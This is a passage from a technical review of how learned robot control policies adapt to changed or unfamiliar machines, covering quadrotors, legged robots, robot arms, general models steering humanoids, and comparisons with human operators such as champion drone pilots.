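The simpler policies still matched or beat SPARC in some tests. On the rallycross track, the policy without memory finished a lap in 95.6% of the time taken by the game's built-in driver, compared with 96.3% for SPARC. The policy with raw history was about as fast as the one without memory. In a separate test on simulated robots in unfamiliar winds, the raw-history policy scored 1,367 on a one-legged hopper and SPARC scored 1,348, a difference too small to mean much. On a two-legged walker, the policy without memory scored 2,496, close to SPARC's 2,528, but the raw-history policy scored only 1,535. An estimator seems most useful when the machines differ enough to need different driving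 and the task is long enough for mistakes to accumulate.

A March 2025 update to the game's physics tested the policies on a change the researchers had not designed. On Grand Valley, the share of unusual cars that completed a lap fell from 98.1% to 97.1% with SPARC, from 95.1% to 81.6% with rapid motor adaptation, and from 93.2% to 74.8% without memory. With the policy given the cars' true properties, it fell only from 93.2% to 91.3%, although that policy had no memory and no information about the update. Inference from experience therefore can't be the only reason a policy kept working after the update. These figures seem to come from one trained policy per method, and none of the racing policies has driven a real car.

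Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, found another case where estimates worked better than the supposedly true values, on a real 31.5-gram quadrotor. Their student estimates three forces and three turning moments from the last 64 observations, which include the signals to the motors. With a central load of 25% of the aircraft's weight, the average position error was 3.0 cm with the estimates, 4.0 cm with forces calculated from the known load and 16.0 cm with neither. They suggest that the calculated forces were slightly wrong because the load's mass and position were not exactly as assumed. The explanation for the unusual cars doesn't apply here, because the load adds about 0.08 newtons, which is within the training range of up to 0.1.

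The estimator also had a reality gap, estimating a steady force on the real aircraft when nothing was pushing it. Saj and colleagues corrected this with data from three short flights and added a term that accumulates the height error. The policy without estimates lacked this term, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inference. The method also assumes that all four motors respond alike, which stops being true as they wear. Even so, the method did much better than domain randomisation alone. The randomised policy shook so badly without any load that the team judged it unsafe to fly with a load.

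### Retraining inside a learned model

Another approach is to collect data on the changed machine and retrain the policy. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) did this with a two-legged, point-footed robot weighing about 19 kg. They had trained its policy with loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients no lower than 0.4. They then gave the robot a 15 kg payload, about 80% of its own weight, or put it on an oiled floor.

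The method begins in simulation, where a policy and a neural network model of the dynamics train side by side. The model predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. For each new condition, the engineers

1. record about 30 minutes of movement on the changed robot, using 20 different policies saved during the original training;
2. adjust the dynamics model until it predicts these recordings well, then freeze it;
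3. retrain the policy by reinforcement learning on motion that the model generates, without using the robot.

A policy that trains inside a model can learn to exploit the model's errors, just as it can with a simulator. The model therefore makes several predictions at each step, and the reward falls when they disagree:

reward = task reward − σ

where σ measures the spread of the predictions. Disagreement is a sign that the model has left the region its data cover.

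Dai and colleagues compared the result with four other methods in simulation. The version of rapid motor adaptation they used was trained on the wide ranges, which included both test conditions. The table gives the percentage of ten-second commands that the robot carried out without failing.

| Method | 15 kg payload | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3 | 54 |
| Wide randomisation | 0 | 0 |
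| Rapid motor adaptation | 70 | 95 |
| System identification, then retraining | 96 | 0 |
| Retraining in the learned model | 97 | 99 |

Under the widely randomised policy, the robot stayed up by walking on its knees, which counted as failure. System identification fitted the added mass and the friction coefficient to the recordings, and the policy was then retrained in the corrected simulator. With the payload, this method was almost as reliable as the learned model. On the slippery floor, it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time. The learned model clearly outperformed rapid motor adaptation with the payload, where it also reduced the error in following the commanded speed from 0.44 to 0.24 m/s. The two methods performed similarly on the slippery floor.

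On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials under each condition. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five with the payload and all five on oil. Dai and colleagues did not test the other adaptive methods on the real robot, so the evidence for preferring retraining to rapid motor adaptation comes only from simulation.

The learned model fails in ways that are hard to notice. In one example, a model trained on data from only one policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once. Data from many policies reduced this problem. With the amount of data held constant, drawing it from 320 saved policies instead of one raised the retrained policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90. Longer generated motions also made the results worse, because small prediction errors accumulate. When Dai and colleagues extended the motion from two seconds to 20, success on the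 slippery floor fell from 93.6% to 12.6%. Removing the penalty for disagreement lowered success from 93.6% to 77.6%, and making the penalty ten times as large lowered it to 60.4%, because the policy then barely changed.

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also updates only the dynamics model but doesn't retrain the policy. The robot uses the updated model to compare possible command sequences while it runs, as the six-legged robot of Nagabandi and colleagues did. Separate networks, trained in simulation and then frozen, score each predicted outcome. The reasoning is that a new surface changes what a command does but not what counts as progress. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, a four-legged robot made substantially better progress over a Teflon-covered slope and over soft foam. The model predicted a firm foothold on the Teflon before the update and a slip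 afterwards.

When Levy and colleagues also let the network that interprets the sensors change, performance collapsed, because its output no longer matched what the frozen networks had been trained on. Freezing also limits improvement, because further data stop helping once the frozen judgements can't distinguish a good outcome from a slightly better one.

### Half a second or half an hour

The two approaches suit different situations. Rapid motor adaptation uses half a second of history and can respond while the machine is still upright. Retraining needs about half an hour of data, plus computing time. That is practical for a warehouse robot that will carry heavier loads starting next week, but too slow for an aircraft whose ailerons have just reversed.

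Collecting the data can also be dangerous. Kumar and colleagues rejected the idea, arguing that a robot without a suitable policy would fall repeatedly and damage itself within the few minutes needed. Dai and colleagues consider their collection safe because all 20 policies were moderate variants of one that could walk. But that original policy failed in every trial with the payload and on the oil, so their recordings presumably contain many failures. They leave safer collection to future work.

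Retraining should work further beyond the training range than a student with frozen weights, because it can produce new behaviours, while the student can only choose among those it has already learned. The experiments don't test this directly, because the version of rapid motor adaptation in the walking comparison had trained on heavy loads and slippery floors, and nobody ran one that had trained on the narrow ranges. The comparison does show that a policy specialised for one condition can beat a policy prepared for many. Dai and colleagues don't report testing the specialised policy with the 15 kg load removed again.

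Some methods fall in between. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) freezes a humanoid robot's policy and uses real walking to tune only z. This leaves few numbers to learn, but limits the robot to behaviours that some value of z can produce. *QuadVerse* (2026) keeps the ordinary simulator, adds a learned correction to its dynamics and retrains a walking policy in the corrected simulator. The new policy followed its commanded path more closely in all five real tasks, with ten trials of each. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) updates a similar correction while the aircraft flies.

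The two approaches also allow different checks before use. A student's weights don't change after training, so engineers can run it through millions of simulated changes, including changes mid-run, and the results apply to the network they install. They can't check its response to a fault that the simulator doesn't contain. A monitor could compare the student's estimates with those from training, but if the student misidentifies an unfamiliar machine as a familiar one, the estimates will look normal.

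When engineers retrain a policy for a new condition, they know what the condition is and can test the policy in it before anyone relies on it. They can also hold back some recordings to check whether the model predicts them. That check is necessary but not sufficient, because the retrained policy may move in ways that no recording contains. For the robot on point feet, the adapted model's predicted returns had correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 with the true returns, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Engineers also have to verify the policy again after every retraining, and most of the evidence then has to come from real trials. Five trials are very few, since a policy that succeeds only 60% of the time would still pass all five about once in 13 attempts.

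## One policy for many machines, 2023 to 2026

For years, laboratories trained a separate policy for each model of robot. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled recordings of different robots from many laboratories so that one policy could learn from all of them. By 2026 researchers had trained single policies on a thousand simulated quadrotors and on hundreds of thousands of simulated robot arms.

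People may call a policy general because it flies a heavier quadrotor than any it trained on, moves an arm with a different number of joints, or tidies an unfamiliar kitchen using a robot it trained on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a claim of zero-shot transfer depends on what the testers held out. One model it describes works in new scenes without any data from them, but only on a type of robot it trained on. Success in a new room is therefore weak evidence about a new robot, and vice versa.

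### A thousand quadrotors and one small network

Quadrotors all take the same four motor commands but differ in mass, size, inertia, how thrust rises with the motor command, and how quickly the motors respond. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one policy in three stages to handle these differences.

1. A computer draws 1,000 simulated quadrotors at random. It draws a few basic quantities independently and calculates the rest from them, so that the proportions are physically plausible. The thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the maximum thrust divided by the weight, goes up to 5.
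2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate teacher for each quadrotor. The teachers receive the true motor speeds and outside forces, which most real quadrotors can't measure.
3. A single student learns to match all the teachers. It flies each simulated quadrotor without being told which one it is, and training reduces the squared difference between its commands and those that the quadrotor's own teacher would have issued in the same states.

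The training data comes from the student's own flights, as in DAgger, except in the first ten of 1,000 rounds, when the teachers fly. The method discards the old data after each round, which DAgger does not do. Training one teacher took 31 minutes on one processor core, and training all 1,000 teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop. Training the student took another 1.9 hours.

Rapid motor adaptation used one teacher for all systems, whereas Eschmann and colleagues used a separate teacher for each quadrotor, so learning to fly one can't make control of another worse. They had first tried to train a single recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning, much as in RL², but it showed no sign of converging.

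The student has 2,084 parameters. Its inputs are position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and its own previous command, and it sends commands straight to the motors. Its memory is 16 numbers that it updates at every step. Even on the smallest aircraft tested, it uses less than a tenth of the available computing power.

To find out what the memory contains, Eschmann and colleagues flew each of the 1,000 quadrotors through 100 new simulated episodes and fitted a linear formula that predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio from the memory's 16 numbers. On data held back from the fit, the formula explained 95% of the variation in the ratio, and its estimates improved as each flight went on. The network wasn't trained to estimate this ratio, so it presumably learned to do so because the teachers' commands depend on it. But the quadrotors were the same ones used in training, and being able to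 predict the ratio from the memory doesn't prove that the policy uses it.

The team then flew the policy on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with different motors, propellers and flight software. On a 35 g Crazyflie tracing a figure of eight every 5.5 seconds, the typical tracking error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained only for that aircraft. The shared policy's horizontal error was about a quarter larger, at 0.19 m compared with 0.15 m. It still did better than two other learned policies tested on the same path in earlier work. Across all the quadrotors, the error on this path ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 m.

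That is a small loss for a policy that needs no retuning. Eschmann and colleagues compare the policy to a driver getting used to a new car. However, they count nine of the ten aircraft as within the training range, so these flights mostly test new combinations of familiar properties. The tenth had a flexible frame, while every simulated frame was rigid. Ten aircraft are also too few to show that failures are rare.

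Other tests went further outside the range. The policy kept control after the team replaced one, two or three of the two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, although every simulated quadrotor had four identical propellers. It recovered from a blow that tilted the aircraft by more than 90°. It also took over in mid-air while the aircraft was moving at 4.5 m/s, which is demanding because the policy's memory is empty then and its first commands are a compromise between the teachers.

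### Height errors and late signals

In a second simulator, the policy flew a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, more than twice the highest in training. It stayed stable and followed fast paths, but with a substantial error in height. A quadrotor with ratio R hovers at 1/R of its maximum thrust, so this one needed only about 8% to hover, while those in training needed at least 20%. This difference is a likely reason for the height error.

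A high thrust-to-weight ratio doesn't by itself make a quadrotor difficult to control. Eschmann and colleagues cite an earlier racing policy, without memory, that flew two quadrotors with ratios of about 5.8 and 11. Their own policy tracked excellently when they limited the simulated aircraft's thrust to five times its weight. Making a machine resemble the training machines can be easier than making a policy extrapolate, but here it means giving up more than half the thrust.

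On the real aircraft, errors in the simulated dynamics mattered less than delays and other details of the flight software. Some quadrotors, whose velocity readings came directly from a motion-capture system, bobbed slowly up and down. The team reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds, or one to three of the policy's steps. They think the policy uses changes in velocity to estimate the effects of its earlier commands, so when the signal arrives late, it matches each change to the wrong command. The rule for estimating b in the first section failed for the same reason.

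The memory that lets the policy handle a new mass also makes it sensitive to the interface. Eschmann and colleagues propose also varying the interface delays during training, which would probably help, but only with the kinds of delay included.

The open-source autopilot software PX4 includes the policy, and its documentation page, *RAPTOR*, marks the policy as experimental. The page warns users to check that their motors are in PX4's standard order. A quadrotor with two motor cables swapped would have ordinary dynamics, but the policy's corrections could tilt it the wrong way, as happened to the Embraer with reversed ailerons. The page also recommends a spring-loaded switch that returns control to a conventional mode as soon as the pilot lets go.

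### Describing the body to the policy

Robot arms are harder to control with one policy because an arm with six joints needs six joint commands and one with eight needs eight. Many shared policies instead command only the gripper ("move 2 cm to the left"), and software for each arm works out the joint angles. But the policy then doesn't take into account the arm's size and shape, which can limit how it reaches an object. For example, a short arm may be able to reach a distant cup only from the side, so a policy that always grasps from above will fail.

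Hiding the body can also make results unpredictable. *PointPilot* (2026) tested X-VLA, a general robot policy, on two arms absent from its training, the ARX and the Piper. X-VLA rang a bell in 99% of trials on the original ALOHA robot, 97% on the ARX and 1% on the Piper. Its average success over seven tasks fell from 90% on ALOHA to 25% on the Piper. A test on one new robot therefore reveals little about how a policy will perform on the next. The paper's own method, which predicts how the object should move and leaves the rest to each robot's controller, averaged 88% on ALOHA and 71% on the Piper.

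Another approach gives the policy a description of the robot's body, usually taken from the manufacturer's file listing its links and joints. *PolyMorph* (2026) uses such files to control walking robots with different numbers of legs. Its training had to keep robots that are easy to control from dominating the learning at the expense of harder ones such as bipeds. *RecMorph* (2026) reports that one shared policy for four models of four-legged robot did better on average than policies trained separately for each. Sharing a policy therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, although the training included all four models.

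A description of the robot helps most when two robots are easy to confuse. According to the *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the Piper and Piper-X arms have identical sensors and the same number of joint readings but different geometry, so a policy without a description gets no direct information about which arm it is moving. The description can also be missing or out of date. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) deals with this by estimating the body's properties from recent movement.

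### OmniAct's graph of joints

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, used descriptions of this kind on a much larger scale. Their policy receives camera images, an instruction in words and a graph of the robot, which works as follows:

- Each joint is a node, and so are the gripper's tips. A node records where the joint is, which axis it moves along or around, whether it turns or slides, and its present reading.
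- The positions are relative to each camera, so the network can compare the place of an elbow with the place of a cup in the same coordinates.
- The number of links between two nodes affects how strongly the network relates them, which tells it how the arm fits together.
- The output has a slot for each node, up to 12. A six-joint arm uses fewer slots than an eight-joint arm, and training ignores the empty ones.

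The network produces commands with a method called flow matching, which refines random numbers in small steps into a plan covering 31 time steps. The robot carries out the first eight time steps, then takes new images and plans again.

Training needed a very large number of arms, so a computer generated random designs. It rejected the 84.4% that collided with themselves, then rejected 97.5% of the rest because they couldn't reach typical grasps, leaving about one design in 250. Planning software then tried to make each arm pick things up, put them down, or open or close objects such as drawers. Fan and colleagues refer to one million arms, and the successful demonstrations cover 800,196 of them.

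The policy was tested in 2,000 simulated episodes, each with an arm and a scene that had not appeared in training. The comparison included a version of π0.5, a general robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, that was trained on real recordings from one model of arm, the Franka.

| Policy | Success on held-out arms |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17.8% |
| OmniAct's training data, no graph | 57.9% |
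| OmniAct | 63.0% |
| OmniAct with half the training arms | 56.5% |
| OmniAct with an eighth of the training arms | 36.2% |

Most of OmniAct's lead over π0.5 comes from the training data, since the policy without the graph had nearly as large a lead. The graph adds about five percentage points. The held-out arms came from the same random generator as the training arms, so they were new arms of a familiar kind. Using fewer arms also meant using fewer demonstrations, so the last two rows don't separate the effect of the variety of bodies from the effect of the amount of data.

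Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which looks at the images and writes commands for the robot. On the three kinds of task that both models attempted, Astra succeeded in 41.1% of episodes and OmniAct in 64.7%. Astra kept trying new approaches after failures, and its success rate rose to 54.8% when it was allowed twice as many steps. Judging by the margins of error, these figures come from only about 73 episodes, because the team had a limited budget for using Astra. Astra had no special training on these arms, but it still did far better than π0.5, which succeeded in 10.1% of episodes on the same kinds of task.

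The tests on real robots give the best evidence for the graph. The team tried 20 arrangements of objects on each of two arms, neither of which OmniAct had trained on. The Franka is fairly typical of the training arms, but the OpenYAM's reach of 0.76 m is shorter than that of about 99% of them, and it carried a gripper that no policy had trained with.

| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
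| OmniAct's training data, no graph | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, in a version trained for each arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Twenty trials are too few to be sure that 13 is better than 7, but 13 is clearly better than 0. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on many arms lets the policy handle similar bodies, while the graph helps with bodies at the edge of the range. The results fit this conclusion, but the evidence comes from only one unusual arm. Three other general policies, including π0.5, had no support for the OpenYAM and either failed or moved unsafely on every attempt.

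The graph depends on accurate measurements of joint geometry and camera positions, so a bent link or a knocked camera would give the policy an inaccurate description of the machine.

### Steering an existing policy

It may be possible to adapt a general policy to a changed robot without retraining it. Han and Niranjani (2026), in *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, did this with π0, which predates π0.5. Like π0.5, π0 makes its plans by refining random numbers, which it does in ten steps. They ran π0 on the original robot and on the changed one, kept the plans that succeeded, and trained a small second network, the classifier, to tell which robot a plan came from.

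Let x be a partly refined plan, p_new(x) how common such plans are among the successes on the changed robot, and p_old(x) the same for the original robot. The classifier estimates log(p_new(x)/p_old(x)). Its gradient with respect to x is the direction in which a plan comes to look more like a success on the changed robot, so each refinement step adds

nudge ∝ ∇ₓ log(p_new(x)/p_old(x))

with a cap at 20% of π0's own step. The weights of π0 never change, and on one set of tasks the classifier needed only about 23 attempts on the changed robot for each task it learned from.

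In simulation, Han and Niranjani made the robot's controller softer, delayed its commands, or did both. Over 12 combinations of controller and task set, their method raised success from 72% to 80%. Before testing six further controllers, they publicly predicted that at least four would show a clear gain, but only three did. Results were worse for damaged joints. With weak wrist motors, the method improved results on two arms and worsened them on two others. With a locked wrist, it cut success from 68.5% to 36% because it steered π0 towards plans that needed the wrist to turn.

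They also found that simple rules can work better than the guidance when the fault is known. If commands arrive 0.2 seconds late, the robot can send the commands planned for 0.2 seconds ahead, and this alone gave 97.5% success. The guidance can only favour some of the plans that π0 already tends to produce, so it cannot help when the changed robot needs a movement that π0 never makes. The two researchers also could not find a reliable rule for when to use the guidance.

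### Dream-1

The broadest claim is for Dream-1, which Dream Labs, a start-up whose founders came from Nvidia, released in October 2026. The company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports that Dream-1 can control two-armed robots without any data from them, even when the tasks and places are also new.

Dream Labs' examples include up to five runs on each of 27 simulated robots and 21 clips of real robots, including the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot. The company chose which simulated runs to include, so they can show that success is possible but not how often failures occur.

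Lü Qian (2026) describes some of Dream-1's limits in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In Dream Labs' own evaluation, the model averaged a score of 59% per attempt. It outputs where the grippers should go but doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles, at the limits of a joint, or on arms with very different geometry. Dream Labs sells fine-tuning on a few demonstrations for such cases.

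The founders' earlier research model, DreamZero, did well on one robot but was far from general. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes how DreamZero predicts video of what will happen together with the robot's commands, and reports that it adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, a version trained on the Franka succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on the real Franka, the most of any policy. It succeeded only 10% of the time on the held-out simulated arms when it had no data from them.

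### A general model above, fast controllers below

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra offer another way to handle unfamiliar places and tasks. Humanoid robots often have three layers of control. A slow model interprets the instruction and the camera images, a learned policy turns its decisions into movement commands, and a fast controller coordinates the joints. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) removed the middle layer. Astra chooses directly from a library of skills (walking to a place, picking up, putting down and opening a drawer) and receives a success or failure signal from each one.

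A Unitree G1 robot first explores the room. Astra then builds a simulated copy of the room from the recordings and uses it to remember things that are out of view. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the island and threw away spoiled cartons. In a second demonstration, a person asked for their medicine, and the robot found it in a drawer and handed it over. These demonstrations have no measured success rate, but the place was new and nobody had scripted the tasks. The robot's body was not new to the system, and a different humanoid would need its own skills, or at least its own underlying controllers.

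Astra can't replace the fast controller because it is too slow. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that an attempt to have it directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second lasted five seconds. A later Huxiu article, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), reports that a single decision took 18.56 seconds in another test, enough time for a controller running at 50 commands a second to issue 928 commands. The general model can decide which drawer to open, but the fast controller still has to respond in the second after a foot slips, with all the limits described in earlier sections.

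*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight configurations of real robots. The model had access to demonstrations beforehand and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It beat earlier methods by wide margins, and on one benchmark the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate because it detected failed actions and tried again. It did better when it commanded the gripper, which again leaves precise movement to other software, than when it set joint angles.

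On real robots, safety limits, mechanical limits and the need to act in time gave Astra fewer chances to try again, so it could no longer gain much by taking more steps. Its observations could also go out of date while it was still deciding. This is the same kind of delay described in the first section, but much longer, and it would matter a great deal in a kitchen with a child or a pan of hot oil.

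The most direct test of new places is a November 2026 benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which general models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice runs per task, then faced ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details, keeping only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without knocking anything over, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. A new room seems to be a smaller obstacle than delicate handling, even on a robot the model has practised with.

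### Does broader training only widen the known range?

Eschmann and colleagues argue that if training covers nearly every machine people will use, then nearly every new machine will be in distribution and the policy won't have to extrapolate to control it. They believe that their simulated quadrotors already cover well over half of those in use. OmniAct's results also support training on more machines, since success on held-out arms rose from 36% to 63% as the number of training arms grew eightfold.

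The objection is that this widens the known range without improving the policy outside it. The quadrotor with a ratio of 12 and the policy that never succeeded on the OpenYAM are examples. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported a similar result for a general model. Demonstrations raised Astra's success on four humanoid tasks from 71% to 91%, but they helped less as the tests moved further from what the demonstrations covered.

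The objection matters less in ordinary commercial use. Most new drones and robot arms resemble existing ones, and a policy that works on nearly all of them is valuable even if it never extrapolates. The objection is more serious where a failure can kill, because training on a wide range for each property doesn't guarantee that a particular machine is inside all of the ranges. The RAPTOR simulator describes a quadrotor by 11 numbers. If each number for a new aircraft had an independent 95% chance of lying within its training range, all 11 would do so only 57% of the time. In practice the numbers are correlated (heavy aircraft have large inertia), so the true figure should be higher, but the chance of falling outside at least one range grows with every property that matters.

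Scaling up training is also an inefficient way to remove the last failures. Going from half of OmniAct's training arms to all of them cut the failure rate from 43.5% to 37.0%, a relative drop of about 15%. If every further doubling cut failures by the same proportion, reaching a 1% failure rate would take about 22 more doublings, or over four million times as many arms. This is a crude projection from two points, and a larger network or longer training might well improve on it. In an interview for *Scientific American*, the journalist Béchard quotes a similar estimate, that each step towards generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data.

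Building known structure into a policy may take less training data than having the policy learn it. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) describes a policy that receives no joint readings and works only with the positions of objects relative to the gripper. In simulation, it averaged 80.2% on five arms it had not trained on. General robot policies scored close to zero on the same test, and the best earlier method designed for transfer scored 33.0%. The laws of geometry are the same for every arm, so a policy that has them built in doesn't need a large number of examples to learn them. OmniAct's graph provides some of the same benefit.

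Adding more machines or better geometry does not prepare a policy for a property that was left out of its training. The RAPTOR policy, for example, would not have learned to handle delayed signals from any number of simulated quadrotors whose signals arrived on time. An engineer can at least compare a new quadrotor's mass and thrust with the listed training ranges before it takes off. No such list exists for a general model such as Astra, whose training was never organised around machines.

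## Human and machine operators compared, 2015 to 2026

Researchers who build adaptive policies often take people as their standard. Eschmann and colleagues introduce their quadrotor policy, RAPTOR, with the example of a driver in an unfamiliar car. Learning to drive smoothly takes a lot of practice, but an experienced driver usually needs only a handful of tries to get used to a car that steers, brakes and accelerates quite differently. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning can't adapt this way, and engineers have to retrain them after even small changes to the machine.

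The driver is a plausible illustration, without measurements of real people, and it makes human adaptation look easier than it is. Someone who has driven for an hour a day for ten years has about 3,650 hours of practice. Manufacturers also design cars to be familiar. They put the pedals in the same order, and every car turns right when the driver turns the wheel to the right. Cars differ mostly in how strongly they respond, which is the size of b in the one-variable loop, and this stays within a narrow range. The driver also knows that the car is new and can test the brakes gently in a car park, whereas the crew of flight KC1388 had to deal with their reversed ailerons in the air.

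RAPTOR also had a lot of practice. Its 1,000 teachers each trained for a million steps. At 0.01 seconds a step, that is about 2,800 hours of simulated flight, not much less than the driver's total. This excludes the flights that the student made while learning from the teachers. RAPTOR and the driver differ more in the variety of their practice, since few drivers have tried anywhere near 1,000 cars. Hours are a crude measure of experience, but both the driver and the policy had trained for a long time before the handful of tries.

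### What people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they face something new. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Players knew that they should finish quickly but not what the goal was. The researchers altered the game and gave each version to 120 new players.

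| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces support the figure | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous objects look attractive, and useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hide the surfaces, and no two ladders or platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
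| Decoy blocks hide where the plain blocks are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Recognising a key or a spike helped players, but seeing that an object was there helped them more. With every visual cue hidden, they moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing, so the average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

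Reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to only about three minutes. The players could still see what was happening, and a mistake just sent them back to the start. The keys were reversed from the beginning of the game, so this result is little evidence of how people handle a sudden reversal during play. Dubey and colleagues also made a version for themselves with reversed gravity, scrambled keys and no visual cues. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

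A reinforcement learning agent that began with no knowledge of the world served as a comparison. The full game was too large for it, so the comparison used a smaller one. People finished that game in about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the meaning of the pictures hidden. The agent needed about four million actions in both cases. Hiding the pictures' meaning cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even then, the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals.

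Such knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found rewards hidden elsewhere.

People can also acquire this kind of knowledge through varied practice. In experiments that Daniel Braun, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues published in 2009, participants steered a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. Some practised with angles that kept changing at random, so they could not learn a single correction. This group later learned a new, fixed angle faster than people without this practice, and had less trouble switching to the opposite angle. They seem to have learned that the angle was what varied, much as a meta-learned policy learns which properties of a system to identify. The tracking experiments of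 the 1960s, in which people adapted in about three seconds, also used participants who had practised on several kinds of system.

### Racing drones against champions

The best-known contests between human and machine operators are drone races, but these have mostly compared skill on a practised course rather than the ability to adjust to a new one. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports races between a system called Swift and three human champions. According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, they flew in June 2022 on a purpose-built track in a hangar near Zurich.

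Swift combines the drone's camera images with its motion sensor readings to estimate where it is on the track. A small neural network turns this estimate into a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same kind of command the pilots give. The engineers first trained the network in simulation. They then recorded real flights on the track, used them to model the errors in the simulator and in Swift's position estimates, and continued the training with these errors included. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's.

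Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If the two sides were evenly matched, a given side would win at least 15 of the 25 races about one time in five, so the wins are modest evidence that Swift was better. Its lap times are stronger evidence. It flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time, and its laps varied less. Some of the human variation was deliberate, because a pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing. Swift had no information about its opponent's position and always flew to minimise its expected time. It lost ten races, four through collisions with the other drone, four through hitting a gate and two because it was slower.

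Swift and the pilots had unequal interfaces. Swift had motion sensors, while the pilots sat on the ground and could not feel the drone accelerate. Swift's delay from sensing to command was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. The stability limit given earlier for tracking tasks requires crossover frequency times delay to stay below 1.57, so the pilots' delay allows a crossover frequency of at most 7 radians per second, and Swift's allows at most 39. A person can't make up that difference by learning. The pilots' one advantage was a camera that refreshed 120 times a second, compared with 30 for Swift's.

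Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that people handle crashes and changes in lighting better than Swift. A pilot can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Pilots also cope when lighting changes the look of the whole track, whereas Swift's vision can fail if the surroundings no longer match its training. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary by Guido de Croon, who adds wind, less clearly defined gates and other drones to the conditions that such a system would have to handle before it could beat people in any environment. The races did not measure performance in these cases, which are the ones where adaptation matters.

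In April 2025, an autonomous drone from De Croon's university, Delft, won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots who included three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. The drone used a single forward-facing camera, and its network commanded the motors directly. The victory is better evidence of racing skill than a laboratory demonstration would be, because the team did not run the event. But one tournament with one type of drone can't show how the network would perform with a damaged propeller or on an unfamiliar aircraft.

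### The same drone on a new track

A drone-racing policy trained on one track can in effect memorise a single path and fail when the track changes. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, found that such a policy crashed when a gate was added, even though the gate lay on the path the drone already flew.

To help the policy handle unfamiliar tracks, the researchers trained it on many tracks at once. A program draws a smooth curve through space and places gates along it, so that every training track is physically possible to fly. When the policy's score on a track levels off, the computer replaces that track with a new one. The resulting policy finished 69.8% of its attempts on unseen tracks in simulation, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method and none for policies trained on a single track. A version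 that used images from a simulated camera finished 60.8%.

On four tracks designed by people, the policies trained on each single track were still faster, with lap times on average 14.5% shorter than those of the general policy, which had never trained on these tracks. The general policy also completed all four tracks with a real drone.

Green and colleagues say that even inexperienced pilots can usually finish an unseen track on the first attempt without crashing. They didn't test any pilots, so their work doesn't show whether 69.8% is close to human performance. The rate is poor for any serious use because, they note, one crash at racing speed often destroys the drone.

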